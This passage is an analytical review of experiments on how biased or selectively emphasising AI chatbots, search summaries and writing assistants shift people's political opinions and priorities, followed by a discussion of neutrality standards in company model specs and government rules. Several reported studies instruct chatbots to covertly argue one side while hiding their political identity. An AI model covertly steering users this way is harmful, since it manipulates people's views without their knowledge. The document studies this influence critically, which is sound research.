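In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to imagine being the mayor of their city and to divide leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. About half the participants were Democrats and half were Republicans. They proposed a split, received a chatbot's feedback and exchanged at least three messages with it, then decided on a final split.

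The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far less capable than current models. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions. They instructed one version to respond as a "radical right US Republican" who wanted more money for public safety and veterans, and another to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" who wanted more for schools and welfare. They also told both to hide their political identity. The third version was neutral.

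People moved money in the direction the chatbot favoured, even when it disagreed with their party. The table shows the average change in each area's share of the money, in percentage points:

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

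These are changes between a person's first and final split, and some of them might have happened with any chatbot, so the comparison with the neutral version is more informative. In that comparison, the clearest effects were on schools and veterans among Democrats, and on schools and public safety among Republicans. The evidence for the other changes is weaker. The researchers measured every change right after the conversation, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

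The chatbot commented on each person's own proposal with instructions to favour particular areas, and 48 percent of participants asked for its opinion, so the experiment tested advocacy as well as emphasis. Fisher and colleagues found that the versions also framed the choice differently. For instance, the conservative chatbot talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. The framing may have contributed to the effect, but the experiment can't separate it from the recommendations. A test of emphasis alone would need a chatbot that discussed one area at greater length without recommending more money for it.

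About half of the people who talked to a partisan chatbot recognised that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that these people were less affected than the others. This is weak evidence against the inference explanation, which predicts that people will discount a source whose choices they distrust. But the researchers asked about bias only after the conversations, and recognition of bias was not randomly assigned. The people who noticed it may have differed from the others in ways that also made them easier or harder to influence.

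### Why moving money is not the same as changing priorities

It is tempting to interpret the budget results as changes in priorities, since people gave more to some issues and less to others. However, a decision about money also depends on what people think the money would achieve. A simple way to represent this is

value of extra money = importance of the issue × how much the money would help

Suppose Marta rates the importance of schools at 9 and public safety at 6. She also rates how much extra money would help each one, giving schools 2 and public safety 3. Multiplying the two ratings gives 18 for both, so she divides the money equally. The chatbot then tells her that better street lighting would prevent many crimes at low cost, and she raises the 3 to a 5. The product for public safety is now 30, so she moves money there from schools. Her importance ratings have not changed, and schools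 still matter more to her.

People may also allocate money differently because their political beliefs have changed, even if their priorities have not. Two people can both consider poverty their city's worst problem, while one thinks welfare relieves it and the other thinks welfare makes it worse. If a chatbot persuades the second person that welfare works, that person may allocate more money to welfare without becoming more concerned about poverty. The parties disagree about spending on most of the areas in Fisher and colleagues' task, so beliefs of this kind could easily have affected the results.

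Because the total was fixed, participants could give more to one area only by giving less to another. When Democrats cut the schools' share after talking to the conservative chatbot, they may have come to think schools were less important, or they may only have needed the money for veterans. Participants were also dividing leftover money rather than the whole budget, so their choices may have depended on what they thought each area already received.

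Asking people to rate the importance of each area before and after the conversation would have helped to show whether the chatbot changed their priorities or their views about spending. If Democrats had moved money to veterans without changing their importance ratings, a change in their views about spending would have been the more likely explanation.

### Rating defence spending

When people rate each area separately, they don't have to trade one against another. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked US adults whether the government should spend less or more on defence. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), before and after exchanging at least six messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued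 for lower spending, argued for higher spending or stayed neutral. They told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, for instance by mentioning deficits or essential spending.

Average support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for increases, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that argued for increases had a clear effect, with a gap of 0.43 points, but the gap of 0.19 points for the one that argued for cuts could easily be due to chance.

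The decline in the neutral group could also be due to chance. If it is real, discussing the defence budget may itself make some people want a smaller one, perhaps because it reminds them of other uses for the money. A control group that talked about an unrelated subject would have helped test this.

Dropout makes the results less certain. The researchers recruited 514 people but analysed only 336, because the others lost their connection, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. If people who disagreed with a persuasive chatbot were more likely to drop out, the chatbot would look more effective than it was.

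Wise and colleagues also report that arguing against people's values could backfire. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending than before, compared with nine of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot. With groups this small, a difference of three people is weak evidence that the arguments for cuts backfired.

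The results for other areas show that the choice of measure matters. Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, and changes in these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Yet the chatbot that argued for defence cuts often suggested using the savings for education and health care, and many participants agreed. Because the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, participants could lower their support for defence spending without raising it for anything else. If participants had done a task like Fisher and colleagues', they would have had to give the money to another area, and the same conversation might have seemed to make schools a higher priority.

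Separate ratings avoid this problem, but they still measure support for spending. One participant who talked to the neutral chatbot said a defence budget was important but added, "I think too much money is being spent on defense." A survey question about spending alone would record defence as a low priority for that person, while a question about importance alone might record it as a high one.

### Adding the missing question

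Researchers could get more direct evidence with fairly little extra work by adding a question about issue importance to the kinds of experiments they already run. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes one with a suitable design. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six language models and one of 12 policy topics. Some then discussed proposals on that topic with the model, while the others talked to it about travel. The researchers measured people's views on the proposals. If they had also asked everyone to name the country's most important problems, they could have tested whether discussing a topic made people more likely to name it.

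Such a test would show the effect of discussing a topic, which could differ from the effect of what an answer emphasizes. Comparing the six models would come closer to showing the effect of emphasis, because participants received the same suggested opening message whichever model they had, although they could edit it. If one model's first answers about energy were mostly about household bills and another's were mostly about pollution, researchers could check whether the two groups later named different problems.

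Voting-advice chatbots would be useful for studying more open questions, such as how the parties differ, because the chatbot then selects which issues to compare. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* reports three experiments with a chatbot that gave young adults information from official party documents. Using it improved their knowledge of the parties' positions and had weaker effects on how they evaluated the parties and which one they preferred. Measuring priorities as well would show whether people came to care more about the issues the chatbot selected.

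The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues shows roughly how large such an experiment would have to be. Its main comparison included 2,566 people. Split into two equal groups, that many people would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to about 25 percent in the share naming an issue. If the chatbot's emphasis reached only 60 percent of the treatment group, as the mentions of a basic income did, the effect among those people would have to be about 8 percentage points to be detected.

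## Do emphasis and framing in AI answers change how people judge an issue?

An AI answer can change what people think about an issue without changing how important they consider it. If a chatbot spends three paragraphs on the cost of the tram and one line on cleaner air, Marta may turn against the tram but care about transport as much as before. In several experiments on opinions, researchers randomly varied what an AI-written text emphasised.

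### One page, two summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had the same 12 results, shown in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. The control group saw only these results. The other participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the 12 results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

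On raw milk, for example, participants then rated drinking it on a six-point scale from bad to good, said how likely they were to drink it, and gave their view on restricting its sale. The table shows each group's difference from the control group, in points. Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the product or fluoride.

| | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
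| Intention to use it | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Policy views | +0.06 | −0.34 |

The benefit summary's effects on intentions and policy views could be due to chance. The other four are clearer.

Comparing the two summaries with each other is more informative than comparing them with no summary, because both groups then saw the same amount of AI text. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The summaries added nothing that wasn't already on the page, so the comparison is close to a test of emphasis alone.

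The raw milk study didn't test emphasis alone, because people don't read everything on a page. Half of the participants finished the study in under five minutes. Someone who read only the benefit summary learned several facts in favour of raw milk and none against it, even though the facts against it were further down the page. Xu and colleagues found that people spent about as long on the page with or without a summary, but that doesn't show which parts they read.

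Comparing the same summary in two positions avoids some of this problem. Moving the harm summary from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.26 points. For the benefit summary, the shift was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. This is the best evidence so far that an AI text's prominence can change opinions when its wording stays the same, though the effect is small.

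In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found something similar for shopping. They gave 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order.

### Accurate history that leans one way

People who use a chatbot to learn facts may not expect it to affect their opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 1,912 Americans and two historical events. The events were the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

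Each participant read about both events in one of four versions: a Wikipedia summary, GPT-4o's default summary, a GPT-4o summary with a deliberately liberal framing, or one with a deliberately conservative framing. All the AI texts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

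Readers of the default AI summaries were 0.10 points (0.14 standard deviations) more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. A shift of that size would result if one reader in ten moved by a whole point. The liberal versions of the summaries moved opinions by 0.21 points in the liberal direction, and the conservative versions moved them by 0.11 points in the conservative direction. Shu and colleagues describe the default effect as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, but the averages were 3.47 and 3.57, so that description depends mostly on their falling on either side of 3.5.

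The default effect also disappeared when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Smaller groups give less precise estimates, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group. The result for the liberal framing is more robust because that framing moved all three groups by about the same amount. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

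### Emphasis or new facts?

A reader of the Seattle summary may have become more favourable to strikes because the text described the strikers sympathetically, or because it mentioned something the Wikipedia version left out. Shu and colleagues' main results don't separate these explanations. The difference matters because facts seem to account for much of chatbots' persuasiveness. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* summarises experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots that argued from facts, some of them wrong, were more effective than those that discussed a candidate's personality.

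Even with the facts held constant, a change of opinion can come about in two ways. Suppose someone's attitude to fluoride is a weighted average of how good they think its benefits are and how bad they think its harms are:

attitude = *v* × benefits + (1 − *v*) × harms

If a person rates the benefits at +4 and the harms at −2, and gives both equal weight (*v*, the weight on benefits, is 0.5), their attitude is +1. A summary that stresses harms might lower *v* to 0.25, which would lower their attitude to −0.5 even though their ratings of the benefits and harms haven't changed. Or it might convince them that the harms are worse, say −4, which would lower their attitude to 0 with the same weights. Xu and colleagues asked only about the overall attitude, so their experiment can't show whether the weights or the ratings changed. Asking people to rate each benefit and harm, and then how much each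 one matters, would help distinguish the two.

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a relevant test on their chatbot platform. For about a week, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. One version had instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer harms. The other gave benefits and harms roughly equal weight. On an index of five questions, people who had used the benefits-only version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media.

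Their answers differed mainly on the harms. People who used the benefits-only version agreed less that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health and that scientists consider social media harmful, but barely more that it keeps people connected. That makes sense, because both versions covered the benefits and only one covered the harms. The test suggests that omitting information can affect people's views as much as including it. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis, because the benefits-only version was also instructed to persuade, cite favourable studies and steer web searches towards them.

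Wise and colleagues say that the chatbots in their defence-spending experiment presented the same accurate facts framed through different values. But the chatbots also argued for opposite policies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of framing from that of advocacy. Among these studies, only Xu and colleagues' comes close to separating emphasis from facts, and its position test comes closest.

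### Writing with a biased assistant

Many people encounter AI text as suggestions while they write, for example in an email program that offers to finish their sentence. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from a model instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help.

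People who received the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also moved opinions more than the list did. People in the suggestion and list groups both saw the model's arguments, so new information is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Writing with the suggestions seems to add to it, though the suggestions, unlike the list, also responded to what each person had typed.

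The shift also occurred among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words, so it was not confined to people who let the model write for them. This result is less conclusive because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may have differed from the others to begin with.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied the writing process by interviewing 19 people straight after a writing task while replaying the session on screen. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, either alone or with a model that favoured one side. In that experiment too, writing with the model increased support for its side in both the essays and a later opinion survey.

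The interviews suggest that when a writer pauses to think and a suggestion appears about two seconds later, the writer decides whether they agree with it instead of working out what to say next. Writers who agree often keep the suggestion and add an example from their own life. One participant had planned to write mainly about the good side of social media, but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions on these subjects "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with the suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so the model still influenced which points the essay covered.

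Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics to see whether this happened on a larger scale. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the suggestions and 14.5 percent of the final essays. When a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. That would raise a topic that otherwise appears in 20 percent of essays to about 50 percent. The odds that the topic appeared in the words people typed themselves were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20 percent to about 29 percent.

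These odds probably overstate the model's influence. It based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so someone who started writing about addiction was more likely to receive suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal". Comparing the essays written with each assistant gives stronger evidence, because the original researchers assigned the assistants at random. Essays written with the positive assistant contained more about global connections, and those written with the critical one contained more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

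Bhat and colleagues reasonably compare this to agenda-setting, because people rejected suggestions they disagreed with but could only judge the ideas the model offered. However, the researchers measured which topics people wrote about within one issue. Someone who writes three sentences about online bullying because a model suggested it may not consider it an important problem the next day.

### Do people notice, and does it help?

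Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study mostly felt in full control of their essays, since they could reject or edit anything. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Shoppers in Wang and colleagues' study said they found customer reviews more helpful than AI summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more.

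Comparing randomly assigned groups is more reliable than asking people to judge their own reactions. On average, Velez and colleagues' participants noticed only slightly when a chatbot quietly argued against their views on a basic income over eight weeks. Afterwards, they rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" than the control group did, and 0.12 points higher for feeling biased. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they didn't send detectably fewer messages.

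Noticing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't necessarily protect people from being persuaded. Velez and colleagues also had some participants talk once to a chatbot that openly argued against their view. These participants were far more likely to say it was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations), yet it changed their opinions about ten times as much as the covert version did. Their opinions might have changed even more if they hadn't noticed.

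Warnings have had mixed results. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short message telling some of them that the chatbot was biased against their party did reduce persuasion.

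The two studies used different warnings and different tasks. A warning that a chatbot is hostile to one's own party gives people a clear reason to distrust it. People may also find it easier to discount an opponent's arguments in a conversation than a phrase in their own essay. The inference explanation of agenda-setting predicts that people will discount a source they distrust, so DiGiuseppe and Robison's result fits it better than the writing experiment's result does. But neither study tested emphasis on its own, and a warning that a chatbot talks too much about crime might work differently from a warning that it is lying or taking sides.

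### Do small effects add up?

*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the history experiment, suggests that the experiment's effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. This is a common argument for taking small effects seriously, and the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing it.

Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinions on a basic income 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the trial moved them 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated support for paying every adult $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

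Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations. But even for the people it reached, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. As in the encouragement designs described earlier, this estimate is the average effect divided by the increase in the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once, which was 51 percentage points among those assigned to it. The mentions were also brief, with the sentences that named a basic income typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

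The trial is weaker evidence about what would happen with heavy exposure. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but most people encountered the subject too rarely for much to accumulate. The chatbot argued its side an average of 1.9 times to people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings, compared with 0.8 times to those whose conversations had offered the fewest. The effect was no larger in the first group, but a difference of about one conversation is little evidence about the effect of fifty.

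Whether small effects add up also depends on how quickly they fade. The social media test provides rare data on this, because Velez and colleagues kept asking the same questions after they had removed the instructions. The effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more, and was down to 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended. This is roughly what we would expect if 84 percent of the effect survived each week, and half of it survived four weeks. If each new conversation adds the same amount and old effects keep fading at the same rate, the total levels off at

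long-run effect = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share left when the next one happens)

With one such conversation every four weeks, the total effect would level off at 0.34 standard deviations, about double the effect of a single conversation. With one every week, it would reach just over 1 standard deviation, about six times the effect of a single conversation. The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, because the twentieth repetition of an argument is unlikely to persuade people as much as the first. Small effects can therefore add up, but only if people discuss the same issue again before the last effect has faded.

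Most people probably don't return that often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5 percent were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one on any of these subjects about every 12 days, and one on a particular issue much less often.

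A chatbot arguing covertly for a basic income may go weeks without an opening to mention it, but every answer about housing has to emphasise some aspects of housing over others, so emphasis could affect everyone who asks. For the effect to build up in one person, the emphasis would have to favour the same conclusion each time. The history experiment measured opinions closely related to the two events, and reading about the Seattle strike one month and the moon landing the next would not obviously move the same opinion twice. Political tilts have been measured in chatbot answers to many different questions and could gradually shift a person's general outlook, but no experiment has followed people for long enough to find out.

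Small effects can also add up across many people. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That is true of almost anything that influences voters, including advertisements and rain on polling day. Velez and colleagues also say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Their estimate is more useful for judging this than Williams-Ceci and colleagues' half a point, because it includes people whom the chatbot's arguments never reached. But the same covert instructions might have a smaller effect in ordinary use, because the researchers' payments and changes to the platform gave the chatbot extra chances to make its arguments.

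### Has anyone tested priming?

In all these experiments, people judged an issue or a product. A chatbot would be priming people if its emphasis on an issue led them to give that issue more weight when judging a politician or party. No published study so far appears to have tested whether chatbots do this.

The experiments in *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* come fairly close to testing priming, because they included evaluations of parties. The effects on these evaluations were weaker, but that is not evidence against priming, because a change in the weight people give to issues can raise some people's ratings of a party and lower others'.

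Suppose half of voters rate a party 8 out of 10 on climate policy, half rate it 2, and everyone rates it 5 on everything else. If climate has a weight of 0.2 in the overall rating, the two halves rate the party 5.6 and 4.4 overall, for an average of 5. A chatbot that talks mostly about climate might raise the weight to 0.5, which would move the ratings to 6.5 and 3.5. Every voter's rating would have changed by 0.9 points, but the average would still be 5, so comparing averages would miss the change. The priming regression described earlier would detect it.

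## What would neutrality require of an assistant's choice of emphasis?

A chatbot that never gives an opinion still has to decide what to mention. Suppose 15 issues have come up in Marta's city election and the chatbot has room for four. It can choose and order those four in 32,760 ways (15 × 14 × 13 × 12), none of which requires it to express an opinion.

Longer answers still require a choice of emphasis. The models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested asserted only some of the listed arguments even when they had 1,000 words, and an answer that included everything would still have to put something first. OpenAI says in its *Model Release Notes* that a February 2026 update made ChatGPT more reliable at placing the most important information upfront. That helps when someone asks how to reset a router, but voters disagree about which information on an election is most important.

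A chatbot could refuse to list any issues, but then it would be least helpful to people who know least about the election. Someone who already knew about the water pipes could still ask about them, while Marta would learn nothing. If the chatbot does answer, it needs a standard for how much room to give each issue.

### Five standards and one question

Suppose Marta asks, "What are the main issues in this election?", and the chatbot answers in 200 words. Two candidates are running for mayor. One campaigns on housing and transport, and the other on crime and schools. Neither mentions the city's water pipes, which engineers expect to fail. Marta has told the chatbot that she cares most about her journey to work and her son's school. With invented figures for the city, five plausible standards would divide the 200 words like this:

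| Standard | Housing | Crime | Transport | Schools | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal room for each candidate's issues | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Public concern | 80 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Experts' judgement of severity | 60 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| News coverage | 40 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| What Marta says matters | 0 | 0 | 120 | 80 | 0 |

Equal room is the easiest standard to check. The chatbot doesn't have to judge who is right or popular, so a newcomer gets as much room as the sitting mayor. The standard works well for a question with two clear sides, such as whether to build the tram line, if both have reasonable evidence. But a list of issues has no natural sides. If each candidate counts as a side, the water pipes get no room because both candidates ignore them. If each issue counts as a side, the result depends on how issues are categorized, and splitting housing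 into rents and homelessness would double its room.

Letting the public decide what an election is about has a good democratic case behind it. A chatbot that gives each issue space in proportion to public concern weighs every resident's priorities equally and keeps its company's own views out. But its answers also repeat what people already worry about. Only 5 percent of residents name the water supply, so it gets 10 words, and a chatbot that listed only the top four issues would omit it. People who relied on that list would be less likely to hear about the pipes, which would help keep the water supply at the bottom of the next survey.

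Marta may be asking because she doesn't know what is wrong with the city, and experts often do. Expert judgment is the only standard that puts the water supply first. An engineer might estimate that a water main has a 10 percent chance of bursting each year and that a burst would cost $200 million, an expected loss of $20 million a year. An education researcher might estimate that 500 children a year leave school unable to read well. Experts can judge how severe a problem is within their own field, but they can't settle which of these two problems is worse, because that depends on values, and an engineer's values count for no more than Marta's.

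If the chatbot follows news coverage, it adds no agenda of its own. Marta hears about the same issues as neighbours who read the local paper, and the answer is more current than one based on last year's survey. But editors choose stories partly because they are new or dramatic, so a burglary can be reported the next day while a pipe can corrode for 40 years without coverage. A chatbot that matched the coverage would copy this imbalance.

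Following the user's priorities respects Marta's right to decide what matters and gives her far more detail about the things she asked for. But it leaves out three of the five issues, so she can't reconsider her priorities in light of problems she never hears about. If everyone received answers like this, residents might share fewer priorities. The case for this standard is much weaker when the chatbot guesses Marta's priorities from passing remarks.

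Neutrality is difficult here partly because "main issues" is ambiguous. It could mean the issues that most worry residents, the ones that dominate the campaign, or the ones that will do most damage if the next mayor neglects them. A chatbot can reduce the problem by telling Marta which meaning it has used. Instead of saying "The main issues are housing and crime," it could say "In the latest survey, residents most often named housing and crime," which tells her where the ranking came from and lets her check it.

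### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On topics with several perspectives, models were to make the best case for each one and give it attention based on how widely people accepted it and how well the evidence supported it.

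This rule combines public opinion with expert judgement but doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose 70 percent of residents believe the tram will relieve traffic, but most transport studies predict little change. The belief would deserve most of the space based on its public acceptance but very little based on the evidence. One of OpenAI's example answers, to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", seems closer to giving each side equal space, with three sentences for arguments in favour and three for arguments against.

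The rule also concerns viewpoints rather than issues, so it doesn't cover a list of election issues that merely leaves out pensions. If a gap in the training data caused the omission, it doesn't reflect an agenda either. OpenAI counted concealing relevant facts as steering, which could apply to a missing issue, but again only if the omission reflected an agenda.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't directly cover. Choosing issues for a voter seems to be one of these. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, describes objectivity as a strong default in the new version. Users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing their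 preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Two additions could still affect emphasis. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that the model should integrate this information "silently or naturally" when possible. This makes conversation smoother, but if ChatGPT moved air pollution to the top of a list because Marta once mentioned her son's asthma, she might never find out why.

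Under the new version, models should also consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The same reasoning would support telling Marta about the water pipes. This guidance therefore comes closer than the rule on viewpoints to covering which issues a model raises, but it doesn't help the model choose among the many things Marta may have overlooked.

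OpenAI also tests its models for political bias. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should not be biased in any direction. The evaluation uses about 500 prompts with varying political slants on 100 topics, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI looked for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, reinforcing it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing political questions without justification. MediaPost describes unequal or "asymmetric" coverage as emphasising one side where multiple perspectives are warranted.

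Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had 30 percent less bias than earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and were moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Asymmetric coverage, which is a problem of emphasis, was one of the three most common forms of remaining bias in OpenAI's own tests. But because the prompts supply the topics, the evaluation can't show which topics ChatGPT would have chosen. A chatbot that always listed crime first and never mentioned pensions could still score well if it treated both sides of every debate fairly.

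Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's document with Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, which relies less on rules and puts more emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, to give balanced information on contested questions, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. These instructions mainly cover how Claude treats the sides of an issue and don't specify how it should choose the issues for a list.

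The even-handedness evaluation that Anthropic published in November 2025 also can't reveal a preference for some topics over others, because it only compares answers to requests on the same topic. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. A language model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused either request. This can reveal that a chatbot writes a better essay for one side than for the other.

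### What governments require

A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In October 2025, Axios reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to include the requirements in their contracts.

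The order focuses on ideological content, but its wording could also cover the choice of issues. If a company told its model to bring up border security whenever anyone asked about an election, that would arguably be a partisan judgement. But the ban covers only intentional choices, so nobody would have broken the rule if a model emphasised border security because free websites are full of articles about it. The exception for judgements that users can readily see gives developers some reason to disclose how a model ranks issues.

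The EU's Digital Services Act concerns effects rather than intentions. Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, that service must assess and reduce several "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. A chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it or a service it belongs to. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so the AI summaries in Google's results are part of a service that already has these duties.

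These duties are broad enough to cover which issues a service emphasises as well as how it treats each side, even if nobody intended the emphasis. However, the law sets no standard for how much attention an issue should get. A company could report that it had looked for false claims about voting and found few, without checking whether its answers neglected pensions. A regulator who objected would have to explain why that neglect harmed civic discourse, which would be difficult without evidence that the neglect changed what people considered important.

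### Judging influence by comparison with deliberation

Another approach is to judge a chatbot by its effects on people rather than by its answers. *DeliberationBench* compares these effects with the results of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. The paper argues that people who disagree about which opinions are right can still accept this as a fair way to change minds. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to consider their influence benign.

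The researchers took 65 proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, half of them political, such as taxes, voting rules and energy, and half about chatbots themselves. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, for 10 minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

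Among people who discussed their topic, ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of that change is ordinary inconsistency in survey answers. The researchers then averaged the changes for each proposal, so that movements in opposite directions cancelled out, and compared them with the changes in the deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. This relationship was statistically significant for both sets of topics and did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

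However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations (0.03 points wider), whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. One explanation the researchers suggest but didn't test is that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do.

A correlation with deliberation is also a fairly weak test. Suppose deliberation and two chatbots changed average support for three proposals as follows:

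| Proposal | Deliberation | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| More wind power | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| A higher fuel tax | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

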